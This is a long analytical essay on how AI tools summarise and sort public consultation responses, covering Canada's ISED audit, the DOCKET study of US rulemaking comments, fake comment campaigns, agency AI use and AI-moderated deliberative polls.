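Those percentages are almost useless for judging ISED's work, because in any bell-shaped distribution about 16% of values are more than one standard deviation below the average. A much better summary that raised every score by 0.2 would also have raised the threshold by 0.2, and the same people would have counted as excluded.

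The threshold is more informative when it is used to compare clusters, as in these figures from the April version.

| Cluster | Heading | Responses | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Holistic education and community | Education | 304 | 34.5% |
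| Workforce skills for the digital economy | Education | 335 | 0.0% |

The first two clusters each contained about 7% of the responses under their heading but accounted for roughly 40% of the low scores on trust and 32% of those on education. In the revised audit, low coverage is still concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrust technology and its oversight. Some cluster will always be furthest from a summary, so the important finding is that these clusters held critical and distrustful responses.

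Mahajan describes the critics of educational technology as worried about the exploitation of data, corporate control of what schools use, and the loss of traditional teaching. None of ISED's six sentences on education mentions these points. The closest is a list of concerns about job displacement, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency". On trust, ISED reports that respondents called for audits, certification and oversight bodies, but it doesn't mention that some of them might not trust the overseers.

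Many Canadians share that view. BetaKit cites a 2025 survey by the polling company Abacus Data in which 52% of Canadians said they did not trust Ottawa to protect the public through its oversight of AI. If the low-scoring cluster on trust held a similar opinion, the summary omitted a view that about half the country holds and that a government planning to build trust in AI would need to know about.

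The clusters are also better evidence than Geist's of whether the public agreed. On education, 864 of the 2,496 responses, or 35%, were in clusters labelled as sceptical of AI in education, opposed to AI in society or critical of educational technology. On trust, 34% were in clusters labelled as rejecting, doubting or distrusting AI. The labels are rough, since a model named each cluster from ten examples. Even so, the clusters make it hard to justify the opening of ISED's summary on education, "The respondents had a clear view".

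### What similarity can show

Mahajan treats a low coverage score as a reason to investigate, not as proof that a summary ignored someone. In Mahajan's example, a person writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession, and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement". The score may be modest because the wording differs so much, even though the summary includes the person's point in a more general form.

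A high score can be just as misleading, because embeddings capture a text's subject more reliably than its position. ISED writes that respondents called for "integrating AI education" into schools. A parent's comment that schools should keep AI out of the classroom could score well against that sentence, even though the two take opposite positions. The audit could therefore underestimate how poorly the summary represented opponents of AI.

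Coverage is also measured for a whole response, not for each point in it. If the engineer in the platform gate example wrote a page about passenger safety and one line about the lock, the page could closely match a summary sentence on safety even if the summary left out the warning about the lock. For long documents, *ARC* (2025) instead measures whether a summary covers the arguments in a text, and it found that an argument's position in the text affected coverage. A similar check on consultation responses would come closer to what a minister needs, although someone would still have to decide which arguments matter.

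Scores for individual people are less reliable than the pattern across clusters. When Mahajan repeated the April analysis with two other embedding models, they agreed with the first on whether a response was below the threshold in 86% to 91% of cases. Because about five in six responses are above the threshold, the models would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is only about 0.5 to 0.7. Mahajan's software can create pages where participants check whether a summary represented them, and some would get a different answer from a different model.

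The April version also suggests that some people are overlooked because of how they write. The shortest fifth of responses had coverage about 0.04 lower than the rest, after adjusting for other features of the text. Of the 2,392 people who wrote on both topics, 154 scored below the threshold on both, compared with about 54 expected by chance. But people who reject AI altogether probably wrote much the same thing on both topics, which would also produce this overlap.

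The audit also cannot show that AI caused the omissions. In April Mahajan attributed them to the way language models summarise, but ISED's staff also edited the report, and there was no summary written entirely by people to compare it with. AI may have contributed to the omissions, since models represented unusual opinions slightly less well in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues.

The questions may also have contributed. ISED asked how Canada could "build public trust in AI technologies", which assumes that more trust is desirable. Someone who replied that people are right to distrust AI was rejecting the question, so an official summarising the answers could leave that reply out without intending to suppress criticism.

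ISED could help settle this by publishing the labels its pipeline gave to each response. If the pipeline had a theme for distrust of oversight and the report omitted it, the concern was dropped during the writing. If there was no such theme, the concern was lost earlier, and the people who wrote the report may never have known about it.

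## Public comments on United States federal rules

The Canadian data show which responses the summary resembled, but not whether any response changed the strategy. US rulemaking leaves a fuller record. For each rule, an agency publishes its proposal, the comments, and a final rule in which it must respond to the significant comments. Researchers can therefore follow an argument from a comment to the agency's reply, and sometimes into the rule itself.

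*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compiles 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, along with 17,198 proposed rules and 22,400 final ones.

Their analysis leaves out most of the 42.3 million comments. About 30.6 million went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and the team has not yet linked these to rules. Of the other 11.7 million, about 8.3 million had text that software could use. Many of the rest consisted only of an attachment. Organisations often put their detailed arguments in attachments, so the dataset may under-represent the most technical comments. An agency's tool would have the same gap if it processed only the text typed into the comment form.

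### How DOCKET links comments to rules

Language models extracted provisions from the rules, claims from the comments, and the agencies' answers from the final rules. A provision is a single statement that requires, allows or forbids something. Other software grouped nearly identical comments, so a campaign of 50,000 letters supplied only one set of claims.

An embedding model found the claims closest in meaning to each provision or answer. A small model trained for the task filtered these pairs, and GPT-5-mini then classified the remaining pairs as matches or non-matches.

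The filter had an F1 score of 0.69 on 2,982 held-out pairs. For four agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration, the score was between 0.73 and 0.81. For six others, including the Food and Drug Administration, it was below 0.1, although the test data for each of those six contained at most 25 true matches. GPT-5-mini could reject false matches that passed the filter, but it could not restore true ones that an earlier step had dropped. The process found 88% of about 1,200 known matches from one FCC rulemaking.

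The team also checked the models' labels by hand. The paper's main text reports 50 checked labels for each of eleven steps, but its appendix reports ten or fewer. Both report about 95% accuracy. According to the appendix, the checker saw the model's label first, which makes agreement more likely, as in the non-blind tests of the British tools.

With its first instructions, GPT-5-mini agreed with only 67% of a set of known matches, because it tended to classify a comment as unaddressed when the agency took the opposite side. Agreement rose to 96% after the team added an instruction that an agency can address both supporters and opponents. A similar mistake in the instructions for theme mapping could remove most of one side's comments from a theme.

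DOCKET also leaves out the reasons agencies give for their rules. If a commenter attacks the science behind a rule without mentioning a particular provision, the process may find nothing to match, even though courts often care about such comments.

### What different groups contribute

Spangher and colleagues had a model assign each comment one main concern. The table shows each group's two most common concerns, excluding "other".

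| Group | Most common concern | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Law firms | Legal, 67% | Economic, 13% |
| Industry | Economic, 63% | Scientific and technical, 15% |
| Labour unions | Safety, 39% | Economic, 30% |
| Expert organisations | Public health, 29% | Economic, 25% |
| Advocacy groups | Environmental, 44% | Public health, 11% |
| Individuals | Environmental, 35% | Public health, 20% |

Some of these differences arise because groups comment on different rules, but Spangher and colleagues also found smaller differences between groups that commented on the same rule.

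Individuals wrote about 7.7 million of the 8.3 million comments, so the overall totals mostly reflect their concerns. Labour unions sent roughly 5,500, fewer than one in a thousand. An agency that reports only the overall share for each theme could easily miss that safety is the unions' main concern. Separate counts for each group would show this, if the agency knows who wrote each comment.

Spangher and colleagues report that about 30% of comments contain specialist material, such as a citation of a statute or a technical discussion of one provision. Among individuals, the share is nearly 10%. The 30% cannot be a share of all 8.3 million comments, because even if every comment from an organisation were specialist, the total would be only about 17%. The 30% figure probably comes from a sample or an average that gives the smaller groups more weight. If the share for individuals applies to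 all 7.7 million of their comments, individuals sent more specialist comments than organisations sent comments of any kind.

### How often agencies answer and adopt comments

DOCKET contains several answer rates, and they differ enormously. For the 558 rulemakings that the team studied most closely:

- agencies answered 54% of the comments that the team had linked to a provision;
- they answered 17% of medium and long comments that were not form letters;
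- they answered 6.5% of all comments.

The data do not reliably show that agencies answer most comments or that they ignore more than nine in ten, though someone could cite them for either claim. The lower rates include comments that made no point the agency had to answer, and all three rates leave out answers that the matching process failed to find. When agencies did answer, they agreed with the comment 25% of the time, partly agreed 11% and disagreed 35%. In most of the other cases, they acknowledged the comment or left their position unclear.

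To find out whether comments affect the text of rules, the team examined 1,000 cases in which it had linked a comment to a provision that the agency changed or added. In 11% of the changed provisions, the agency adopted wording from the comment, and in another 12% it addressed the same concern in its own words. For added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%. A person checked 51 cases of adopted wording and confirmed 80% of them.

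The sample excluded provisions that stayed the same, so these figures are not shares of all comments. Similar wording also doesn't prove that a comment caused the change, because the agency may have heard the same suggestion in a meeting or from another commenter.

The Department of Transportation, for example, proposed that airlines tell passengers when staff had loaded and unloaded their wheelchairs. A commenter suggested requiring airlines to tell passengers when a wheelchair had *not* been loaded instead. The final rule required airlines to tell passengers before the cabin door closes, while they can still get off, whether their wheelchair is on board and whether it was too large for the flight. If the comment had been grouped under a theme such as "notifying passengers", it would have looked much like any other that supported the proposal.

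### A useful point may appear only twice

Only about a fifth of proposed provisions received a comment that the team could match to them. Those provisions received 7.8 comments on average, but the median was two. A few provisions received most of the attention, with 36 or more comments on each of the top 5%. Campaign letters are counted once in these figures. The true median may be somewhat higher because the process misses some matches.

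If two people make the same point in a docket with 10,000 comments, an official who reads 200 comments at random has a 4% chance of seeing it. A tool with the error rates used earlier would probably find it, but would also wrongly mark about 300 other comments. In a list of themes ranked by frequency, the point would be at or near the bottom, if it appeared at all.

Most dockets are much smaller than that. The 558 rulemakings averaged about 25 comments with a usable claim, so two comments would be 8% of them. Staff can read 25 comments without AI. The danger is greatest in the few very large dockets, where agencies also have the most reason to use an AI tool.

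Counting comments can still help an agency see which provisions are contentious, and the number of people who raise a concern seems to affect whether agencies discuss it. In the *Conclusion* to his dissertation on pressure campaigns, the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord reports that agencies are more likely to address concerns about distributive justice (who gains and who loses from a rule) when more commenters raise them. However, counting is a poor way to find the suggestion about wheelchairs.

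### Predicting comments without reading them

Spangher and colleagues also built DOCKETBench, a test of whether a model can produce the range of criticisms that people make. The model receives a proposed rule without the comments and must predict the claims commenters will make. For each prediction, the software finds the three most similar human claims, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether any of them makes the same point.

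The team tested five models, all from 2025 or earlier. With a plain prompt, between 18% and 30% of a model's claims matched one that people had made. Asking the models to write as a union, a company or another type of commenter raised this by at most two percentage points. But these personas helped the models cover more of the human claims, up to 60% for GPT-5, mostly because they led it to write many more claims.

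GPT-5-mini's claims were also milder and more procedural than people's.

| Type of claim | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Opposes the proposal outright | 30.4% | 5.1% |
| Suggests a modification | 43.8% | 85.9% |
| Argues from personal experience | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Argues from values | 26.6% | 4.5% |
| Argues about procedure | 15.7% | 60.3% |

When a model and a commenter addressed the same point, most models agreed most often with government bodies or industry and least often with labour unions. Human commenters also agreed with unions less than with most other groups, but the models agreed with unions even less than the human commenters did.

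A low match rate does not mean the models' unmatched claims were bad. More than half addressed a subject that people had raised but made a different point about it. Since most provisions receive only one or two comments, another human commenter might also make many points that nobody else had made. A model could also notice a real fault that every commenter had missed.

DOCKETBench is good evidence against replacing a comment period with a model, because the models tested could not supply the experience and opposition that people did. It is much weaker evidence about tools that analyse comments, because those tools are given the opposition and personal stories as input. Spangher and colleagues warn that a tool might summarise 100,000 comments in the same procedural terms, but they did not test this. An agency could do so by summarising an old docket and checking how much of the outright opposition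 remained. The risk may be greater when a tool selects the "substantive" comments, since a model that associates rulemaking with legal argument might overlook a trucker's story.

The models did better at imitating how people write. Between 65% and 80% of the stylistic features in their comments matched those of real comments on the same rule. An agency would therefore find it hard to recognise AI-written comments by their style.

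### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A college student who opposed repeal used software to submit 7.7 million comments under invented names. Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018) describes bots that used the identities of dead people.

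The data scientist Jeff Kao found more than a million comments for repeal that a program had apparently assembled from a template, swapping in synonyms so that each one looked different. Removing identical comments would therefore not have corrected the count.

The false comments did less damage to the list of arguments the FCC had to answer, because an agency has to answer a repeated argument only once. In its final order the FCC cited individual comments by number, which agencies rarely do, and the political scientist Cassandra Handan-Nader traced about 1,200 of these citations. Spangher and colleagues found roughly nine times as many additional links between the order and the comments, because the FCC also answered comments in groups. It still addressed only a tiny fraction of the comments individually, and could have missed a useful one among the millions of fakes.

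The fraud is a bigger problem for Mendelson's proposal, because a fake campaign could trigger the extra scrutiny she wants for large, one-sided responses. A poll or focus group could at least reveal to the agency that the campaign did not reflect public opinion.

### Unreliable totals

Even the number of comments on a federal rule can be wrong. Until September 2026, the form on Regulations.gov, the main site for federal comments, asked anyone who attached a file how many people or organisations it represented. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, explain that a user could enter any number up to 999,999 and the site added it to the public total. When they tested this on a land management docket, the total rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

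The loophole probably distorted news coverage of a major proposal. In 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed changes to federal grants that would let political appointees decide which research to fund. McKenzie (2026) reported 496,769 comments by the close of the comment period. Haddad and Marcum, in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, argued that the number was probably closer to the 50,000 or so already online. OMB later posted 164,654, about three times the number online when Haddad and Marcum wrote and a third of the reported total.

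Such large errors appear to be rare. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules, Marcum and Haddad found that the numbers of comments received and posted were usually close, but some were far apart. For example, a maintenance order for one aircraft model was listed with 656,575 comments received and four posted. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September but did not correct the old totals.

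The number of posted comments can also be lower than the number received. For a mass campaign, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually posts one sample letter and the number of copies. It received 121,798 comments on its proposal about which waters federal law protects and posted 2,095. Campaigns probably account for much of the difference.

Very large dockets are still unusual, but they are becoming more common. Marcum and Paine found that agencies published an average of about 279,000 comments a year on Regulations.gov from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few dockets with huge responses drove the increase.

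Form-letter campaigns can change the share of comments on each side as well as the total number. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* reports an analysis of about 51,000 comments on the grants proposal, of which 94% opposed and 6% supported it. Form letters made up one in eight of the opposing comments but nearly nine in ten of the supportive ones. Without the form letters, support would have fallen from 6% to less than 1%.

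Tech Policy Press calls the opposition to the proposed OMB rule overwhelmingly grassroots. But Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments* reports that scientific societies opposed to the rule had launched tools to make commenting easier. Someone who uses such a tool may sincerely hold the view and write an original comment, so unique wording does not show that nobody organised the response.

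Form letters were less dominant than their reputation suggests in DOCKET's set of 10.8 million comments from Regulations.gov, where 73% of comments had no near-duplicate. Just 424 groups of at least 1,000 copies made up a fifth of all the comments. The largest campaign sent about 98,000 nearly identical letters to the Department of the Interior about national monuments.

### Comments written with AI

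DOCKET's software identifies copies by their shared wording, so it would count a letter and a thorough paraphrase of it as separate comments. Spangher and colleagues warn that campaigns increasingly vary their text, sometimes with language models. The researchers did not try to detect AI-written comments. Some of the 73% may therefore come from campaigns.

In 2019, Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a plan to change Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health insurance for people on low incomes. He submitted them through a federal government website, where they made up more than half of all the comments. In a survey, people could tell them from human comments no better than by guessing. Weiss then told the government what he had done and withdrew them.

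It is harder to tell who or what wrote the comments in a real campaign. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several American communities who received large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. Fake comments do not always come from language models, as the net neutrality docket showed, and people can also use these models to write genuine comments.

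If 5,000 members of a group each asked a chatbot to rewrite the same letter, software that looks for copies would find 5,000 different comments. A tool that sorts by meaning would probably give them all the same themes, so the list of points would stay the same while the counts rose by 5,000. An agency that needs only the arguments would lose little except time, though it might have to check thousands of citations the chatbot had invented. The higher counts could badly mislead an agency that used them to measure public concern.

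Agencies could try to reject AI-written comments, but this would also exclude people who use a chatbot to turn rough notes about their own workplace into clear English. It is better to check whether a comment's factual claims are true than whether AI wrote them.

### How agencies use AI on comments

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. A Bloomberg report of August 2026, excerpted by SEJ, describes two of them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses an AI agent to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment.

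Stance labels are quick to check and give officials a rough picture of a large docket. However, they are a poor match for what commenters ask for, because nearly 44% of the human claims in DOCKETBench recommended a modification. For example, the person who wanted airlines to report missing wheelchairs supported the rule's aim but objected to its method, and that person's suggestion would be lost under any of the three labels.

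EPA says in a website notice, last updated in October 2025, that it may use AI to identify substantive comments, separate the arguments in them, sort those arguments by topic and summarise individual comments. People draft the agency's responses, which are based on the comments themselves. EPA also tells the public that commenting is not a vote.

The agency's list of AI uses, published in February 2026, seems to conflict with this notice. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) reports that EPA's Region 8, which covers six western states, is testing generative AI to summarise comments and draft responses. Both descriptions could be true if staff thoroughly rewrite the drafts, or if the pilot does not involve rulemaking. Otherwise the notice is out of date. Commenters can't tell from either document whether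 a person wrote the reply.

EPA does not classify the pilot as "high-impact", a label that brings extra safeguards, because the output is not the principal basis for a decision. It classifies a planned tool that would look for "substantive material" in comments on proposed rules the same way. That tool could still have a large effect if officials read only what it selects. Someone editing a draft reply can see its errors, but a comment the tool wrongly sets aside may never be read.

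PNNL, a federal laboratory, tested language models on public comments about environmental reviews. It found simple chat prompts inadequate because the results were inconsistent, hard to explain and sometimes invented, and warned that this could create more work for experts. Its researchers instead divided the job into small tasks, such as summarising a letter and extracting each concern with a supporting quotation. An official can check a quotation in seconds, but finding concerns the model missed takes longer.

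### What EPA disclosed when it repealed the endangerment finding

In 2009 the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and this "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. In August 2025 the agency proposed to rescind the finding. The proposal drew more than 570,000 comments, according to JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*. At one minute per comment, one person would need more than 9,500 hours to read them all.

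EPA posted its general statement about AI while working on the repeal. The statement covers "certain rulemakings" without naming them. *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025) noted that AI could save the agency time but also make the repeal easier to challenge in court, depending on how EPA used it and what it disclosed.

Environmental groups that opposed the repeal asked for a "detailed disclosure" of any use of AI in the rulemaking, according to Inside EPA's *Environmentalists Press EPA To Disclose AI Use In Vehicle, GHG Rollbacks* (2025). In November, state attorneys general who also opposed it repeated, in *Supplemental Comments* (2025), an earlier demand that EPA disclose any AI or other computer models it had used to speed up the work. The signatories, who represented 21 states, the District of Columbia and four cities, did not present evidence that a model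 had analysed the comments.

EPA published the final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), on 18 February. Someone who commented on the proposal cannot learn from the general notice whether AI sorted their comment, which model the agency used, or how staff checked the results.

Law360's *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* reports that lawyers have struggled to learn why, how and when environmental agencies use AI. In March 2026 Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports government whistleblowers, announced that it had requested records of AI use across EPA's regulatory programmes, according to National Law Review's *PEER Seeks Information on EPA's Use of AI* (2026).

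Comments affected the reasons for the repeal. EPA's proposal had relied partly on an Energy Department report that argued others had overstated the dangers of climate change. e-mc2.gr's *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, a repost of an Inside Climate News article, describes how EPA left the report out of the final rule, citing "concerns raised by some commenters". EPA argued instead that the Clean Air Act did not give it the authority to regulate these emissions. The Energy Department report also faced a lawsuit, so the comments may not have been the only reason EPA dropped it. But a tally of support and opposition would have given EPA no reason to drop one piece of evidence and keep the same conclusion.

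### Using AI as an index

Some officials use AI to find comments they should read. Erickson's *AI and Public Comment* presents findings from 26 interviews with staff at state and federal agencies that make environmental rules. One interviewee described AI as "kind of like an indexing tool" for finding where to look, and said it was not a way to have the letters read for them. It helped because there was never enough time to do justice to every comment.

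Interviewees also used chatbots to find what commenters had said about a topic such as erosion, to compare groups, and to prepare for meetings by identifying passages to reread. Mistakes in this work are often easy to spot. For example, if the chatbot points to a letter that does not mention erosion, the official will notice when they read it.

An index is less helpful when officials do not know what to search for. Someone who looked up "cost" and "accessibility" in the responses on the platform gate might never see the engineer's warning about the lock. A search for "any danger the proposal could create" would be more likely to find it, but only if the model labelled the warning as a danger. DOCKET's median of two comments makes this a practical concern, because an official who misses one comment may have only one other chance to find the same point.

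The interviewees disagreed about whether AI belonged in this work. Some hoped it would reduce errors and bias and help them take more account of the public's views. Others worried that they would lose nuance, need time to check the output, and get worse at writing and thinking critically. One did not want to give up human contact with people whose lives or businesses a rule would affect, and thought colleagues with doctorates in analysing such material would be offended by the suggestion that software could replace them.

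Staff also feared that managers would respond to faster tools by expecting more work instead of better work. That could leave officials no time to read the letters they use AI to select. Twenty-six interviews cannot show how common these opinions are, and environmental agencies may differ from others.

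## Deliberative polls and AI-assisted group statements

An agency can use AI to find the arguments in its comments and still not know what the wider public thinks. An ordinary opinion poll would reach people who never comment, but many of them would be hearing about the proposal for the first time. The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, designed the deliberative poll to deal with both problems.

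### How a deliberative poll works

1. Researchers recruit a random sample of the population and ask each person to rate a set of proposals. They usually survey a control group as well, which does not attend the event.
2. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks these materials.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in groups of about ten and agree on questions for experts.
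4. Experts with competing views answer the questions in front of all the groups.
5. Participants and the control group answer the same questionnaire again.

A deliberative poll produces a count, as a consultation does, but the count describes a sample of the public that has heard both sides. Participants don't have to reach agreement or write a joint statement.

A deliberative poll on the platform gate would avoid several weaknesses of the ministry's figure of 62% support. A campaign could not change the result by sending 5,000 letters, because the researchers choose whom to invite. People with no strong opinion would take part alongside those who feel strongly. Participants could also learn how the gate works before giving their final answer.

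However, they could rate only the proposals the organisers had written. If nobody had thought to ask about power failures, the questionnaire could not record a concern about them. A random sample of 1,000 people would also be very unlikely to include the engineer who knew about the lock, whereas she could respond to an open consultation. A result of 70% support would not show why people supported the gate.

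### Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023, Meta worked with the Stanford lab on a deliberative poll about how AI chatbots should behave. According to Democracy Technologies, Meta was the first private company to initiate one to collect opinions relevant to its products. Participants attended two sessions of about three hours, each with a panel of six experts.

Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part, with another 1,108 in control groups. The table shows how the 393 American participants rated three of the proposals on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column shows the change in their ratings minus the change in the American control group, which had about 240 members.

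| Proposal for chatbots | Before | After | Change | Change minus control group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 5.11 | 4.15 | −0.97 | −0.60 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can delete them | 6.98 | 7.50 | +0.52 | +0.51 |
| Give consistent, predictable answers if mainly for information | 7.38 | 7.67 | +0.29 | +0.15 |

On the first proposal, support fell from 44% to 34% and opposition rose from 36% to 52%. But the control group, which did not attend the forum, also became less favourable by about 0.4 points, so the forum accounts for only about 0.6 points of the 1-point fall among participants. On the third proposal, the difference from the control group was not statistically significant.

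In the United States, Chang and colleagues found a significant difference from the control group on four of the 36 proposals they compared, when chance would produce about two. Across the four countries, they found significant differences in 30 of 144 comparisons, when chance would produce about seven. The forum changed some opinions, but the American before-and-after figures overstate its effect. Chang and colleagues add that it is also worth knowing when an opinion stays the same after people have heard the counterarguments.

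Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes a forum held for Meta in November 2025, in which 319 Americans discussed AI glasses. Opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record was 55% before the discussion and 73% after it. Support fell only from 18% to 16%, while the share with no opinion fell from 13% to 4%. Most of the new opposition therefore seems to have come from people who had been undecided or neutral.

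The share of participants who could identify a correct description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, but only 13% knew what kind of data language models use, almost the same as before. The lab's report compares participants with the control group only before the event, so readers cannot tell how much of the change in opinion resulted from the discussions.

### Criticisms of deliberative polling

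Random invitations do not remove self-selection entirely, because people can decline. For the 2023 forum, the polling company YouGov interviewed 4,082 Americans from a panel that people choose to join. About a third were interested in the event, and 393 took part, roughly one in ten of those interviewed. The control group also came from those who were interested, which makes the comparison between the groups fairer, but both groups may still differ from the country as a whole.

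YouGov weighted the answers to match the population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and race. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences, such as unusual curiosity about AI. Nearly 60% of the American participants said they had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, although ChatGPT was less than a year old. Chang and colleagues say the results generalise to each country's population, but this recruitment method cannot guarantee that.

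The organisation that pays for a poll may also influence its scope. The 36 proposals covered how chatbots should behave, but none covered whether Meta should offer chatbots at all. Participants who opposed offering them could reject individual features, but had no way to state their broader objection. An open consultation with a blank text box would at least have let them write it down.

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a different objection. If deliberation changes the participants' opinions, many people who did not take part will disagree with the result and may not feel represented by it. They have not heard the arguments and did not choose the participants to act for them.

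Fishkin's team gives three replies in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*. First, the poll estimates what everyone would think under good conditions, so it represents absent people in a hypothetical sense. Second, broadcasters and advocates can pass on the participants' reasons, which may persuade others. Third, organisers could invite far more people to deliberate, using software to moderate the discussions.

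The first reply explains why a minister might find the result useful, but it doesn't give someone who still disagrees much reason to accept the decision. The second is better because it gives that person an argument to assess, but it requires the organisers to recover the participants' reasons, which the questionnaire mostly does not record. The third would answer Lafont most directly, but many people might be unwilling to give up a weekend to discuss railway gates.

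Critics may also suspect that the briefing pushes people in one direction. Fishkin's team studied a 2021 deliberative poll on climate and energy with 962 participants and a control group of 661. Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change. The team replies that the briefing materials and expert panels were balanced and that the organisers did not aim to persuade anyone.

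The control group rules out the possibility that the whole country changed its mind in the same weeks. It cannot show whether the briefing was balanced, because its members never received the briefing. Researchers could test for balance by giving randomly chosen groups briefings written by people with different views and seeing whether the groups reached similar conclusions.

### AI moderators

Deliberative polls are expensive because they traditionally need trained facilitators, a venue and payments to participants. Enríquez and colleagues note that these costs limit even well-funded polls to a few hundred people. A discussion among 10,000 people in groups of ten would need 1,000 facilitators at once.

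The Stanford lab now holds its discussions by video on a platform that moderates them automatically. In the climate poll, the software managed a queue of speakers and gave each one 45 seconds at a time. It prompted quiet participants to speak, intervened when someone used uncivil language, and moved the group from one proposal to the next. It also asked the participants to judge whether they had covered the arguments on both sides.

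Answers to 22 of the 27 questions that most divided Republicans and Democrats changed significantly compared with the control group. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated human moderators.

But Fishkin's team compared people who deliberated with people who did not, rather than randomly assigning groups to human moderators or the software. The study therefore shows that people can change their minds in discussions moderated by software, but not that the software moderates as well as a trained person. In the 2025 forum on AI glasses, more than 90% of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part, while 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Those reports of influence deserve investigation,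 especially when an AI company is paying for a discussion about AI.

AI can also help participants without running the meeting. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an assistant that suggested how to phrase messages in divisive political chats. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation higher, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Their policy positions did not change, which is some evidence that software can improve a discussion without steering its conclusion.

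An AI moderator may also affect who agrees to attend. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany that found they were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, particularly if they were sceptical of AI. A poll about AI could therefore lose some of the critics it is most important to include. Researchers could test for this by inviting one random group to a discussion with a human moderator and another to one with an AI moderator.

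### Recovering the reasons from transcripts

The Stanford platform transcribes every discussion almost immediately. The transcripts could supply the reasons that the questionnaire leaves out, and language models could sort those reasons into themes, as they do for consultation responses. Meta says it receives "key themes" from the small-group discussions along with the survey results.

Participants' reasons have received less attention than their ratings. Chang and colleagues left most of the analysis of these arguments to later reports. In its report on AI glasses, the lab quotes participants and describes what "many" or "some" of them thought, but does not count how often each reason came up.

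The reasons people give can change what a rating means. In November 2025 the lab ran another forum, on AI agents that act for their users, with 503 people from India and the United States. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about using agents for medical or financial tasks. In the discussions, they were more open to using them if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. A company that saw only a low rating for financial agents might drop the product when it could have added an approval step.

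Fishkin's team used survey questions to investigate why opinions changed in the climate poll. Participants who became more worried about the environment, or more convinced that climate change was a serious problem, also moved further towards supporting climate policies. The link was stronger among participants than in the control group. But the team had to choose the possible reasons in advance, and people's worries and policy views might have changed together for some other reason.

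*Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that different measures of argument quality in deliberations were associated with changes of opinion in different ways. It suggests that participants selectively take up well-reasoned arguments. If so, a tool that only counts mentions of each reason could give too little prominence to one that a single participant explained well enough to persuade the rest of the group.

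No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI identifies the same reasons in deliberative poll transcripts as human coders do. Researchers could adapt the Department for Transport's blind evaluation by having two people separately label the reasons in a sample of transcripts. Speech is harder to label in some ways, because a participant may say only "I agree with her" or raise an argument in order to reject it.

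### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

A deliberative poll ends with individual ratings, while Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine helps a group produce a written statement its members can endorse. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement by exchanging reasons under fair conditions.

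In a typical session, about five people each had five minutes to write a short opinion in private on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" The participants did not talk to one another. Only the machine received all the opinions, which it then processed in four steps.

A language model wrote many candidate statements that combined the opinions in different ways. Tessler, Evans and colleagues give the example of 32 statements in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026).

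A second model used each person's written opinion to predict how much that person would agree with each candidate statement. The system then used these predictions to rank the statements for each person.

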